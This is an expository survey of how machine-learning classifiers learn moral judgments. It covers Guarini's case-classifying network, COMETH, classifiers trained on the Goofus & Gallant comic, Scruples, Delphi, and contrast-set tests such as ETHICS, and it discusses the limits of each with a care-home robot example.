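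Critics therefore asked how a particularist could learn right from wrong. They argued that people learn moral concepts from examples, and that the examples must be alike in ways that only a believer in general principles can accept. Dancy rejected that inference in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) and pointed to artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights, as a possible model. A network follows a mathematical training procedure, but nobody gives it a moral rule. He hypothesized that such a network could extend verdicts to new cases without general moral standards of any kind.

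### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this hypothesis. For a 2006 version, he trained a network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and it generalized to new examples "with some accuracy", according to Graff's *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024). Guarini's *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes a later version.

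In every case in the later version, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add one or more of six motives and eight consequences. If Jill kills Jack to make money, the network should classify the killing as impermissible. If she kills him in self-defence and to protect the innocent, and this saves many lives, the network should classify it as permissible.

The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. It receives a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as a list of numbers. The hidden units process the phrase, and the context units store a copy of the result and feed it back in with the next phrase. After the last phrase, the hidden units represent the whole case. The target output is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

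Guarini trained networks in two ways. In "straight" training, the target stays at zero until the case is complete. In "subcase" training, the network also gets target verdicts before the case is complete. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks could not learn without it. This makes sense for a small set of examples, since each case then supplies several labelled cases.

The network was trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. The clearest test results concern acts that free someone from an imposed burden. The training set had four cases of killing someone for this purpose and four of allowing someone to die for it, and the test set had 33 of each. The network classified all 33 killings as impermissible and all 33 cases of allowing a death as permissible, as Guarini intended.

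The network judged all 66 new cases correctly after eight examples, which is a good result, but the cases are less varied than their number suggests. Within this group the verdict depends only on the verb, so a program that looked only for "kills" or "allows to die" would also score 66 out of 66. The perfect score shows that the network learned to judge by the verb regardless of the other phrases present. It is little evidence of how the network would judge cases where the context should change the verb's effect on the verdict.

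### The map of 326 cases

Guarini then examined how the trained network represented the cases. The values of the 24 hidden units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. To visualize these points, he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. He drew each of the 326 cases as a coloured cone whose position, size, tilt and colours show where the case falls along the first 14 of those directions.

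On the first direction, all the permissible cases fall on one side of zero and all the impermissible ones on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents tend to move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden tend to move it towards the permissible end. Guarini gave the network no information about which cases were alike, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts.

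One case, from a well-known argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, has an unexpected position on the map. Thomson imagines that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die if you unplug yourself. She argues that if you may unplug yourself, abortion after rape is also permissible. Some people agree that you may unplug yourself but deny that abortion after rape is permissible, because they think unplugging yourself lets someone die while abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to classify cases as these people do.

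A companion paper, Guarini's *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), describes the odd case, in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden and as a result avoids nine months confined to bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases.

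"Closer" here refers to Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cluster, relative to how spread out the cluster is. For a point x and a cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix S (a table of how the dimensions vary, singly and together), it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance from a point to a cluster is the number of standard deviations between the point and the cluster's mean. Suppose cluster A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, while cluster B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 6 is 6 units from A's mean and only 4 from B's. But it is 1.5 standard deviations from A's mean and 4 from B's, so it is closer to A by Mahalanobis distance.

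The same example gives some reason for caution about Guarini's result, because a widely scattered cluster is close to almost everything on this measure. The odd case might count as near the permissible cases partly because those cases are scattered. Guarini is not committed to this measure and knows of no research on which measure matches people's judgments of moral similarity.

The case is nearer to the permissible group, but the network classifies it as impermissible, which is awkward for a classifier that works by similarity alone. Guarini sees a parallel with people who reject abortion after rape but find some force in the violinist analogy. The similarity they see between the two cases conflicts with their verdict, and some of them change the verdict.

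### Contributory standards

Guarini's explanation is that the network relies on contributory standards. Under a contributory standard, a feature counts towards permissibility or impermissibility but doesn't necessarily settle the matter. In the weak form Guarini defends, the feature always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts may vary with the circumstances. For example, planning a killing might make it worse in a bank robbery and less bad in a just war if the planning keeps the killing within the laws of war.

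Guarini tested the network on cut-down cases. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, although no training case had that form. He then replaced the verb with a meaningless input that the network had never received, leaving only a person who gains freedom from an imposed burden, and the network classified this as permissible. The two features therefore seem to have opposite effects on the classification. Guarini infers that freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, where similarity is represented, but that killing outweighs freedom at the output, where a second set of weights applies.

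An extreme holist could insist that "killing to escape a burden" works as a whole, with no separate contribution from its parts. Guarini replies that this would leave both the pattern on the map and learning unexplained. If the parts of a case carried nothing over to other cases, a learner would have to store each verdict separately, as in a lookup table, and would have no basis for judging a new case. He had already doubted, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), that Dancy's view could explain why similarity comes in degrees.

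Dancy's own holism is more moderate. It allows features to have a default direction that the context can cancel or reverse, so a particularist can accept everything Guarini found. Killing counted against an act throughout a set of simple cases, but this does not show that it must do so in every case, and nothing in the set resembles the Gestapo example. The pattern Guarini found may also come more from the training method than from what moral learning requires, because a network that receives target verdicts as each phrase arrives is being taught something close to what each phrase contributes.

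Guarini gives the example of a man stuck in the only exit of a cave, where the people trapped behind him will die unless they get out. Killing him to clear the way seems more like gravely wounding him than like asking him to wriggle free. This is easy to explain if killing still counts against the act even when the lives saved outweigh it, but hard to explain if killing doesn't count against the act at all in this context.

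This is persuasive about killing, but less so about borrowed goods, since giving a stolen item back to the thief does not seem even slightly good. Guarini can say that returning a loan counts in favour only if the lender had a right to the item. It is still disputed whether such conditions are "surveyable", his term for few enough to list and use in reasoning. This matters for classifiers too, because they might learn a short list of conditions from a modest set of examples.

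Guarini also identifies a limit that no distance measure would remove. Rape and enslavement both violate a person's autonomy, but descriptions of the two may have no phrases in common. A network trained only on the phrases cannot detect the resemblance. Someone would have to add the concept of autonomy to the descriptions and train the network further.

### COMETH: learning contexts from survey answers

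COMETH, a newer system, keeps separate contexts for each kind of act. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built it from 300 one-sentence scenarios, 50 for each of six core actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They asked 101 participants to respond with "blame", "neutral" or "support" to each scenario in one of six sets of 50, so about 17 people judged each scenario.

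In the first of COMETH's three stages, a language model reduces each scenario to its core action, so that the program compares thefts with thefts. The program then groups scenarios with the same action by how people judged them. It compares the distribution of answers for a new scenario, P, with that of each group, Q, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums P(r) × log(P(r)/Q(r)) over the three responses r. The scenario joins the closest group if the divergence is under 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one.

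In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of participants blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The nearest group averaged 8%, 33% and 59%, a divergence of about 0.06, so the scenario was assigned to that group.

In the third stage, a language model lists descriptive features of each group, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and COMETH learns how much each feature matters for placing a scenario in a group. A new scenario gets the most common response of the group it seems to belong to. Each action has its own weights, so consent can matter a great deal in euthanasia without mattering in theft.

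Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority response about 60% of the time, against about 30% for the same language models asked directly. The 30% baseline is harsh because it appears to count wrongly formatted answers as misses. One of the three models, Llama 8B, gave such answers 20 to 55% of the time, depending on the prompt. Qwen 80B never did, so it allows a fairer comparison. It averaged about 45% alone and 59% with COMETH, and the gain was very uneven.

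| Core action | Qwen 80B alone | Qwen 80B with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |

*Share of scenarios matching the majority response; ranges are across prompts.*

COMETH made Qwen much better on three actions and worse on the other three. On the two kinds of lying, it did about as well as random guessing among three answers. When Morlat and colleagues took each scenario's group as given, the group's usual response matched the majority response to the scenario for 78 to 98% of scenarios, depending on the action. So most of the errors come from failing to recognise which group a new scenario belongs to.

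Even the 60% may overstate performance on unseen cases. Morlat and colleagues used 25-fold cross-validation, each time learning the weights from 48 scenarios of an action and testing them on the other two. But the language model derives the features from groups of scenarios, and some of its features for stealing, such as "login credentials" and "snacks from cafeteria", fit only one or two scenarios. If those groups included the held-out scenarios, the features were derived partly from the test cases.

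### How added context moves language models

COMETH learns its contexts from survey data, whereas a general-purpose language model is already somewhat sensitive to context from its training. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measures this sensitivity with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, and up to three variations of each. A consequentialist variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule (269 dilemmas), an emotional one describes the suffering vividly (138), and a relational one replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member (178). The versions of a dilemma may deserve the same verdict, unlike the two halves of a contrast pair.

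They put the dilemmas to 22 models, the newer ones including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked each question 60 times with varied wording and answer order. They measured the change in each model's probability of choosing the rule-breaking option. It rose for nearly all the models, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that kept to the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

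On average, each kind of context pushed judgments in a consistent direction by a varying amount, which looks more like Guarini's weak standards than Dancy's reversals, but an average can hide reversals in individual dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer also did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the shift could be a response to any extra detail.

A group of 132 people also judged 20 of the dilemmas. Their judgments shifted most with relational context (12 points), then emotional (11) and consequentialist (8), while most models shifted most with consequentialist context. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether it would shift in the same places. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on 35%. Yet OpenHermes tracked human shifts more closely for two of the three kinds of context, with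 rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-Mini.

These comparisons are rough, since with 20 dilemmas a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from none. But they suggest that the care-home robot could agree with nurses on plain refusals and still give the wrong weight to a resident's distress or a daughter's wishes.

The right weight is also not obvious, even when a designer can adjust it. Sauter and Schirmer could raise or lower the sensitivity of Llama-3.1-8B by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which lowered its scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

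### Graff's argument for restricted domains

Graff argues that better weights would not be enough, because moral competence requires moral sensitivity, a practical skill of seeing which features of a situation matter and how. He thinks no finite set of rules can replace this skill, because some of what matters is unique, such as the history of a particular friendship. For example, he says that whether a healthcare robot should alert the family when a patient refuses medicine depends partly on whether the family is overbearing, and families can be overbearing in countless ways. His claim is weaker than Dancy's, since he still gives rules a role as long as someone with judgment applies them.

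This counts against programs that rely on a list of duties, including GenEth. Neural networks can pick out their own features, but many rules fit the same examples, and Graff doubts that a network will learn the one people would. People mostly settle on the same rule because they have a biology and an upbringing in common, which a network does not share. He imagines a robot that has learned to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops the patient from buying that too, because it learned to react to the shape of the food. Graff concludes that good test results are not enough to establish moral competence.

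This is a convincing warning about changed conditions, but it goes too far as a claim about all new cases. The robot's mistake appears only when a new product arrives, and until then its verdicts could be reliable. A large enough random test puts a likely upper limit on the error rate for further cases of the same kind, whether or not the classifier shares our form of life.

Graff accepts that machines may have a role in restricted domains, where people can list nearly all the features that might matter and state without exceptions how they matter. As rules of thumb, he suggests that the decision should belong to public morality, as when someone acts for a government body, and should not be one where officials ought to use personal discretion. Disaster triage may qualify, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it, but judging benefit fraud does not. Between 2004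 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, in part because officials relied on checklists and algorithms instead of looking at individual cases.

By these tests, refused medicine in a care home is a poor domain for a learned classifier. The home may have a written policy, but staff still need discretion to judge whether a resident understands what she is refusing. Graff also thinks a purely learned system is problematic even in a suitable domain, and prefers one with explicit rules. His conditions leave little use for a learned classifier, because if people can list every relevant feature and say exactly how it counts, they can write the rule themselves. Learning would be most useful where people agree on the verdicts but have not managed to state the rule, and Graff's doubts about how a network will continue the pattern apply fully there.

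## Training on one collection of stories and testing on others

Adults agree on nearly all the verdicts in a children's comic about good behaviour but could not easily state the rule behind them, so it is close to the kind of case where learning should help most. One such comic, *Goofus & Gallant*, has run in the American magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. It shows two boys in the same everyday situations, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020, preprint 2019), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues trained classifiers on the comic. They tested the same classifiers on unseen sentences from it and on two unrelated collections of stories, which makes the study the clearest early comparison of local generalisation with transfer.

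### The comic and the two other sources

Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from Goofus and Gallant strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They labelled every sentence about Gallant "normative", meaning that the behaviour conforms to what society expects, and every sentence about Goofus "non-normative". They used half of the sentences for training and the other half for testing.

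They trained four types of model. An LSTM network processes a sentence word by word, here in both directions, while a deep pyramid CNN detects patterns among neighbouring words. BERT and XLNet are transformers, language models that had already been trained on large amounts of text before being trained on the comic. BERT did best, classifying 90.8% of the test sentences correctly. Without training on about 700 sentences from the comic, it got only 61.4% right.

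Twenty people also sorted sentences from the comic, and they matched its labels only 81.8% of the time. BERT was better at telling Gallant from Goofus, presumably because, unlike them, it had been trained on hundreds of labelled examples. It may therefore have learned some patterns that are specific to this comic.

The first new source was *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot outlines for writers. The second was a set of plot summaries from fan sites for science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Babylon 5*. Five crowdworkers labelled each item. The table gives accuracy, with the Matthews coefficient in brackets. "Direct" means the model was trained only on the comic, and "tuned" means it was also trained on some labelled items from the new source. Al Nahian and colleagues do not say how many items they used for this.

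| Model | Comic | Plotto, direct | Plotto, tuned | Science fiction, direct | Science fiction, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68.7% (0.42) | 63.6% (0.15) | 73.7% (0.06) | 51.1% (0.02) | 64.1% (0.20) |
| Pyramid CNN | 75.4% (0.54) | 52.5% (0.06) | 74.8% (0.10) | 52.1% (0.05) | 64.6% (0.16) |
| BERT | 90.8% (0.82) | 74.1% (0.34) | 83.8% (0.54) | 65.0% (0.38) | 87.4% (0.75) |
| XLNet | 84.6% (0.70) | 54.3% (0.31) | 83.8% (0.55) | 73.1% (0.43) | 83.9% (0.66) |
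| Always the commoner label | 51% (0) | 74.5% (0) | 74.5% (0) | 63% (0) | 63% (0) |

The last row is a reconstruction. If a model has accuracy A, precision P and recall R, the share of items that are normative is

π = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

In XLNet's direct test on Plotto, accuracy was 0.543, precision 0.349 and recall 0.915, which implies that about 25.5% of the plot points were normative. The other transformer results on Plotto give almost the same share. The remaining three quarters or so were non-normative, as one might expect in a book of dramatic conflicts.

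### What transferred

BERT scored 74.1% on Plotto, slightly less than a program would score by labelling every plot point non-normative. The pyramid CNN, after extra training, reached 74.8% with a coefficient of only 0.10, so it must have labelled nearly every plot point that way. BERT's coefficient of 0.34 indicates that it had learned more. It recognised 54% of the normative plot points and 81% of the others. But about half of the plot points it called normative were not, which is much worse than its performance on the comic.

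By the Matthews coefficient, both transformers did somewhat better on science fiction than on Plotto. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that the transformers transferred less well to science fiction. BERT's accuracy was lower there, but the mix of labels explains the difference.

The test on the comic was also a poor guide to choosing a model. BERT beat XLNet by 6 points on the comic and by 20 on Plotto, but lost to it by 8 on science fiction. XLNet was too lenient on Plotto, calling about two thirds of the plot points normative when only a quarter were, which a designer could not have predicted from the comic's test set alone.

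A little training on the new source helped BERT a great deal with science fiction, raising its coefficient to 0.75, not far below its 0.82 on the comic. On Plotto, the coefficient rose only to 0.54, and BERT still missed 45% of the normative plot points. The paper's claim that accuracy returned nearly to its level on the comic fits science fiction much better than Plotto.

Part of the loss may come from the labels rather than the stories. The comic's labels record which boy acted, while the crowdworkers labelling Plotto had to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. These standards can disagree, because a betrayal in a melodrama is wrong without being surprising. The twenty people who disagreed with 18% of the comic's labels were following the same procedure as the Plotto crowdworkers. So a classifier that had learned the cartoonists' standard perfectly would probably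 still have lost points on Plotto, because of the concept shift described in earlier sections. The wording of the question matters elsewhere too. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* describes work by Aparna Balagopalan and others on how labels that explicitly reflect value judgments can improve a model's decisions.

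Similar subject matter did not guarantee transfer either. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, tried the comic-trained classifier on ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories about ordinary events such as going for a jog or taking a test. These events seem much closer to the comic than spaceships do, but the classifier "did not transfer well", so they had to collect new labels and train another one. They note that most events in these stories are morally neutral. The comic contains almost no neutral behaviour, because each panel is meant to teach something, so a classifier trained on it has had little chance to learn that most behaviour is neutral.

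### Conflicting accounts of the same results

Later papers by the same research group describe the transfer results more favourably than the original tables do. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), by Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, uses the classifier to reward agents in text games and gives its scores without further training as 83% and 85%. The original tables don't list either figure as a score without further training, and give BERT 74.1% and 65.0%. Most likely, someone copied the scores from after further training, which were 83.8% for both transformers on Plotto, and 83.9% and 87.4% on science fiction. That would explain the 83% but not the 85%, which matches no score in the tables.

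Peng and colleagues also blur the distinction between transfer with further training and transfer without it, which is usually called "zero-shot". They concluded that the classifier achieves good zero-shot transfer, but they had trained their classifiers further on Plotto and science fiction and trained a new one for ROCstories. A designer who relied on either summary would expect a classifier to work in a new setting without examples from that setting, and the original experiment gives little support for that.

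### How solid is the score on the comic?

The 90.8% may be too high if sentences from the same strip appeared in both the training and test sets. Al Nahian and colleagues do not say whether they kept strips together. Sentences from one strip are likely to share characters, places or a theme. *Highlights* is a monthly, so 23 years of strips come to about 276 issues, and the corpus has about five sentences from each. If the researchers divided the sentences at random, about 94% of the test sentences had at least one other sentence from the same issue in the training set.

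Such overlap does not necessarily inflate the classifier's score. It helps when the companion shows the same boy, but when the companion shows the other boy in the same situation, its label is the opposite, so a program that judged by topic would mislabel the case. Splitting the corpus into training and test sets by issue or by year would settle whether the overlap inflates the score.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, used all 1,387 sentences again, with 832 for training and 555 for testing, and BERT scored 94.1%. They also assembled a subset of 819 sentences with their pictures, from strips published since 2001. On this subset, a BERT model given only the text scored 72.9%, a model given only the pictures scored 72.3%, and one given both scored 76.8%. Always choosing the more common label would have scored about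 59%.

Al Nahian and colleagues do not explain why BERT lost 21 points on sentences from the same comic. A smaller training set is very unlikely to be the reason, because the subset supplied 655 training sentences and the 2020 experiment reached 90.8% with about 690. Chance is not enough to explain the drop either. The reported percentages fit a test set of 155 sentences (the listed size is 164), and the Wilson interval for 113 correct answers out of 155 runs from 65% to 79%. The panels may have been divided differently, or the training settings may have differed. Until the cause is known, the classifier's accuracy on new sentences from its own narrow source is uncertain by about 20 points, which is more than BERT's accuracy fell between the comic and Plotto.

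The same paper gives an example that is difficult for BERT to classify. A boy tells his father, "I think I broke your camera", and apologises. Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, so a single label for the sentence can't reflect both.

### What filtering for agreement removes

The science fiction test contained few sentences like the one about the camera, because when a sentence mixed good and bad behaviour, the researchers had split it into separate events. They then dropped any Plotto item on which more than one of the five crowdworkers dissented, which cut that set from 900 to 555. For science fiction, they dropped any event with even one dissenter, which cut the set from 800 to 445.

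With five votes and two labels, "more than one dissenter" means a three-to-two split, so the crowd was divided as evenly as possible on 38% of the Plotto items. If every vote had been a coin toss, the figure would have been 62.5%. These closely split items are near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, where a classifier is most likely to go wrong and where its users may most want help.

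There is good reason to leave out disputed cases, because a classifier's score on them depends heavily on who happened to be on the panel. If 60% of people would call an act acceptable, a panel of five will return the minority's verdict 32% of the time. Filtering gives a fair test of whether a classifier has learned the clear norms, but it doesn't measure how often people would accept the classifier's verdicts in use, where disputed cases also arise.

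If BERT had got half of the 345 discarded Plotto items right, its accuracy over all 900 would have been about 65% instead of 74.1%. After further training, it would have been about 71% instead of 83.8%. The 50% is an assumption, but a classifier would find it hard to do much better on items that split a crowd three to two.

Filtering by five votes also lets some contested acts through. An act that divides the public 60 to 40 has a 42% chance of passing the Plotto filter, and about a fifth of such acts that pass carry the minority's label. The stricter science fiction rule would let through only 9% of such acts.

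The comic is also filtered, in effect, because its cartoonists draw situations with an obvious right answer. People agree much less on why an act is right. For *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues collected 900 annotations of the social principle at stake in a panel, such as politeness or patience, and kept the 772 in which the annotators' verdicts matched the comic's. Other people then read a written description of the scene and chose the principle from a list of 13. They picked the recorded one 14% of the time, compared with 32% for a text-only model and about 8% for guessing. The annotators evidently agreed that Gallant acted well but not on why, and Machidon and colleagues found the same with the ETHICS items.

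### Scruples and the size of real disagreement

Instead of discarding disputed cases, researchers can train a classifier to predict the disagreement itself. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other members vote that the writer, the other party, everybody or nobody is in the wrong, or that they need more information. The anecdotes drew 626,714 votes, with a median of eight each. In the portion for which the paper reports shares, 54% of votes blamed the other party and 30% blamed the writer.

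They also built 10,000 simpler dilemmas by pairing short descriptions of actions at random and asking crowdworkers which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

To measure how far disagreement limits any classifier, Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle. It knows exactly what share of the community would give each verdict on a case, but not which members happened to vote. Nobody can observe those shares, so they estimate the oracle's score in three steps:

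1. From all the vote counts together, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the shares vary from case to case.
2. For each case, they combine this distribution with the votes actually cast, which gives a range of plausible shares, and draw one set of shares at random.
3. They score the draw as if it were a classifier's prediction, repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

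In simulations with a known answer, the estimate was usually within about 1% of it, and at worst within 3%. The table uses macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Oracle | 0.707 | 0.846 |

Even the oracle falls well short of 1. Another of their measures, cross-entropy, gives a clearer picture of the disagreement. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to each vote cast. The lowest achievable value is 0.50 when a community splits 80 to 20, and 0.69 when it splits evenly between two verdicts. The oracle averaged 0.50 on the pairs and 0.74 on the anecdotes, so the typical pair was about as contentious as an 80 to 20 vote, and the typical anecdote was slightly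 more contentious than an even two-way split.

The forum probably overstates everyday disagreement, because people tend to ask strangers for a ruling when they are already in doubt. The comic and the filtered tests understate it. Disagreement about the refusals that a care-home robot meets would presumably fall somewhere in between, but its designers would have to measure it.

The models came close to the oracle on the pairs but fell far short of it on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models can learn basic ethical judgments but struggle to follow complicated stories. This is plausible, and more recent language models follow stories much better than these did. But randomly paired actions often differ greatly in seriousness, so a model can do well on them with little sense of how considerations compete within a single case.

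Lourie and colleagues also changed the classifier's output. A probability of 0.5 from an ordinary classifier can mean either a confident prediction that the community is evenly divided or uncertainty about what the community thinks. Their version instead produces a positive number α for each verdict. The expected share for a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means a more confident prediction. With two verdicts, (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split, but (1, 1) treats every possible split as equally likely, while (50, 50) puts the true share between about 40% and 60%. The change improved the predictions only slightly, but a robot would have reason to treat a refusal that people dispute differently from one the classifier can't judge confidently.

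### Predicting a community's judgments and learning ethics

Scruples deliberately describes what members of a forum think, whether or not they are right. The best-known system that takes this descriptive approach is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021. It gives moral judgments on everyday situations described in ordinary language. Its training data combined several existing collections, including ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, which has 292,000 annotated situations. Critics and defenders disagree about whether a program trained this way has learned any ethics.

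Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, who also co-wrote the Delphi paper, had already argued for the descriptive approach in Scruples, a paper they wrote with Lourie. They distinguish deciding which norms to build into machines, which people must do, from anticipating the norms of the communities where the machines work, which the machines must be able to do. A descriptive classifier does only the second. Its predictions are factual claims that anyone can check by asking the community, so the approach largely avoids LaCroix and Luccioni's objection that there may be no moral facts to score against. Lourie and colleagues add that one community's norms "may be inappropriate when applied to another", and that nobody should deploy their models without careful evaluation.

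Al Nahian and colleagues, who built the comic corpus, are among Delphi's critics. In their 2022 paper, they object that Delphi gives verdicts without the principles behind them, and that it often makes biased decisions because its data, partly from Reddit, contain many inappropriate and biased examples. In their 2025 corpus paper, they repeat the objection in milder terms and recommend the comic as a source written to teach children social norms. Neither paper reports a test of Delphi. The first complaint applies equally to the group's original classifier, which also gave only verdicts. The comic is itself slanted towards mainstream American manners, as its users acknowledge.

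The comic's researchers had to act on the criticism of the data themselves, which strengthens it. They removed 562 of Plotto's 1,462 plot points, explaining that several were overtly racist or misogynistic, and they left out strips from before 1995 because conventions had changed. Both decisions rest on a view about which norms deserve to be learned, which counting votes could not have supplied. A purely descriptive classifier trained on all of Plotto, with labels from readers of 1928, might have predicted those readers' judgments very well.

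Delphi's defenders can answer that people also learn morality largely from those around them, that somebody always selects the lessons, and that the choice of community, unlike most people's upbringing, is open to inspection. This defends a prediction such as "most people here would disapprove", but not a plain "it's wrong". A user who asks Delphi about a situation receives a judgment, and will probably take it as advice whatever its makers intended.

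How much this matters depends on whether the community has authority over the norm. What most people think comes close to settling whether it is rude to shut the door on a salesman, so a classifier that predicts their opinion has learned what there is to learn. But a care home resident's right to refuse a tablet does not depend on what staff usually do. If staff habitually reported every refusal to avoid arguments, a classifier trained on their decisions could predict the next one almost perfectly, yet its answer would conflict with NICE's guidance each time a lucid resident refused.

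## Small changes that should change the verdict

Staff who report every refusal and staff who follow NICE's guidance both report a confused resident's refusal of a tablet, but only the first group reports a lucid resident's. To find out which practice a classifier has learned, its designers could test it on two refusals that differ only in the resident's state of mind. A random test set rarely contains such a pair, so researchers have devised other kinds of test, and a classifier can pass one of them and fail another.

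### Four versions of one refusal

Suppose the care-home robot reads a nurse's one-line note and must either accept the refusal or report it. The table shows four versions of a note about an invented resident, with the results of three crude programs. Program A accepts everything, B reports if the note contains the word "confused", and C reports unless the note contains "clear-headed".

| Note | Right verdict | A | B | C |
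|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mrs Hall, who has been clear-headed all week, refuses her painkiller. | Accept | Right | Right | Right |
| 2. Mrs Hall, who has been confused all week, refuses her painkiller. | Report | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3. Mrs Hall has had her wits about her all week and says no to her painkiller. | Accept | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 4. Mrs Hall, who has never been confused, refuses her painkiller. | Accept | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

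On a random held-out test, A does well simply because most residents are lucid. If nurses nearly always write notes like versions 1 and 2, B and C score close to 100%. These scores are good evidence of how the classifiers perform in an ordinary week, but they don't reveal errors on versions 3 and 4.

Versions 1 and 2 are a contrast pair. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives a general definition. The neighbourhood of a case x contains every case x′ whose distance from x, d(x, x′), is below some small number ε, together with the right verdict for each. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, and a classifier is consistent on it only if it gets every member right. A fails on versions 1 and 2. B and C pass, so their verdicts do change with the resident's state, though for a poor reason. The definition does not specify how to measure d. Counting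 changed words is convenient, but changing one word can make a large moral difference, while changing thirty can make no difference at all.

Versions 1 and 3 state the same facts in different words, so the verdict should stay the same. C fails because it changes its verdict. A passes, as it would on any test of this kind, because its verdict never changes. Testing only with rewordings therefore favours a classifier that gives the same verdict whatever the input, just as testing only with contrast pairs favours one that changes its verdict after any edit.

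If an earlier model worked like B, a test built from its failures would include version 4. A classifier that passes this test does not share the earlier model's weakness, but it may have other weaknesses.

In the remaining method, the designers would remove all four versions from the training set, along with every other refusal whose verdict depends on the resident's capacity, and train the classifier on falls, visitors and requests for privacy. If it then judged Mrs Hall's refusals correctly, the relevant knowledge must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the text its language model was trained on. A failure would be harder to interpret, because nothing in the training set would have indicated that confusion matters.

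Scores on these tests don't estimate how often a classifier will go wrong in use. If 5% of refusals lie close to the point where the verdict changes, and a classifier gets half of those right and 99.5% of the others, it is still right about 97% of the time. In a care home, though, that 5% would probably include refusals by many of the residents who most need someone to notice them.

### ETHICS and its hard test

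*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a crowd-labelled dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five categories. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin relabelled part of it. Commonsense items describe an action that is acceptable or not. Justice items give a reason for expecting some treatment, deontology items include excuses for not doing something, and virtue items pair a scene with a character trait. Utilitarianism items compare the pleasantness of two situations.

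Many ETHICS items come in contrast sets. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reprints a justice group in which the speaker expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner, or at least to take the speaker out to dinner. The expectation is reasonable if the reason is their anniversary or the speaker's birthday, but unreasonable if the reason is that his brother has died or that the speaker cheated on him.

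For justice, deontology and virtue, a classifier gets credit for a group only if it judges every member correctly. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, uses the same scoring. It gives chance levels of 6.3% for a group of four, or (1/2)^4, and 3.1% for a group of five, or (1/2)^5.

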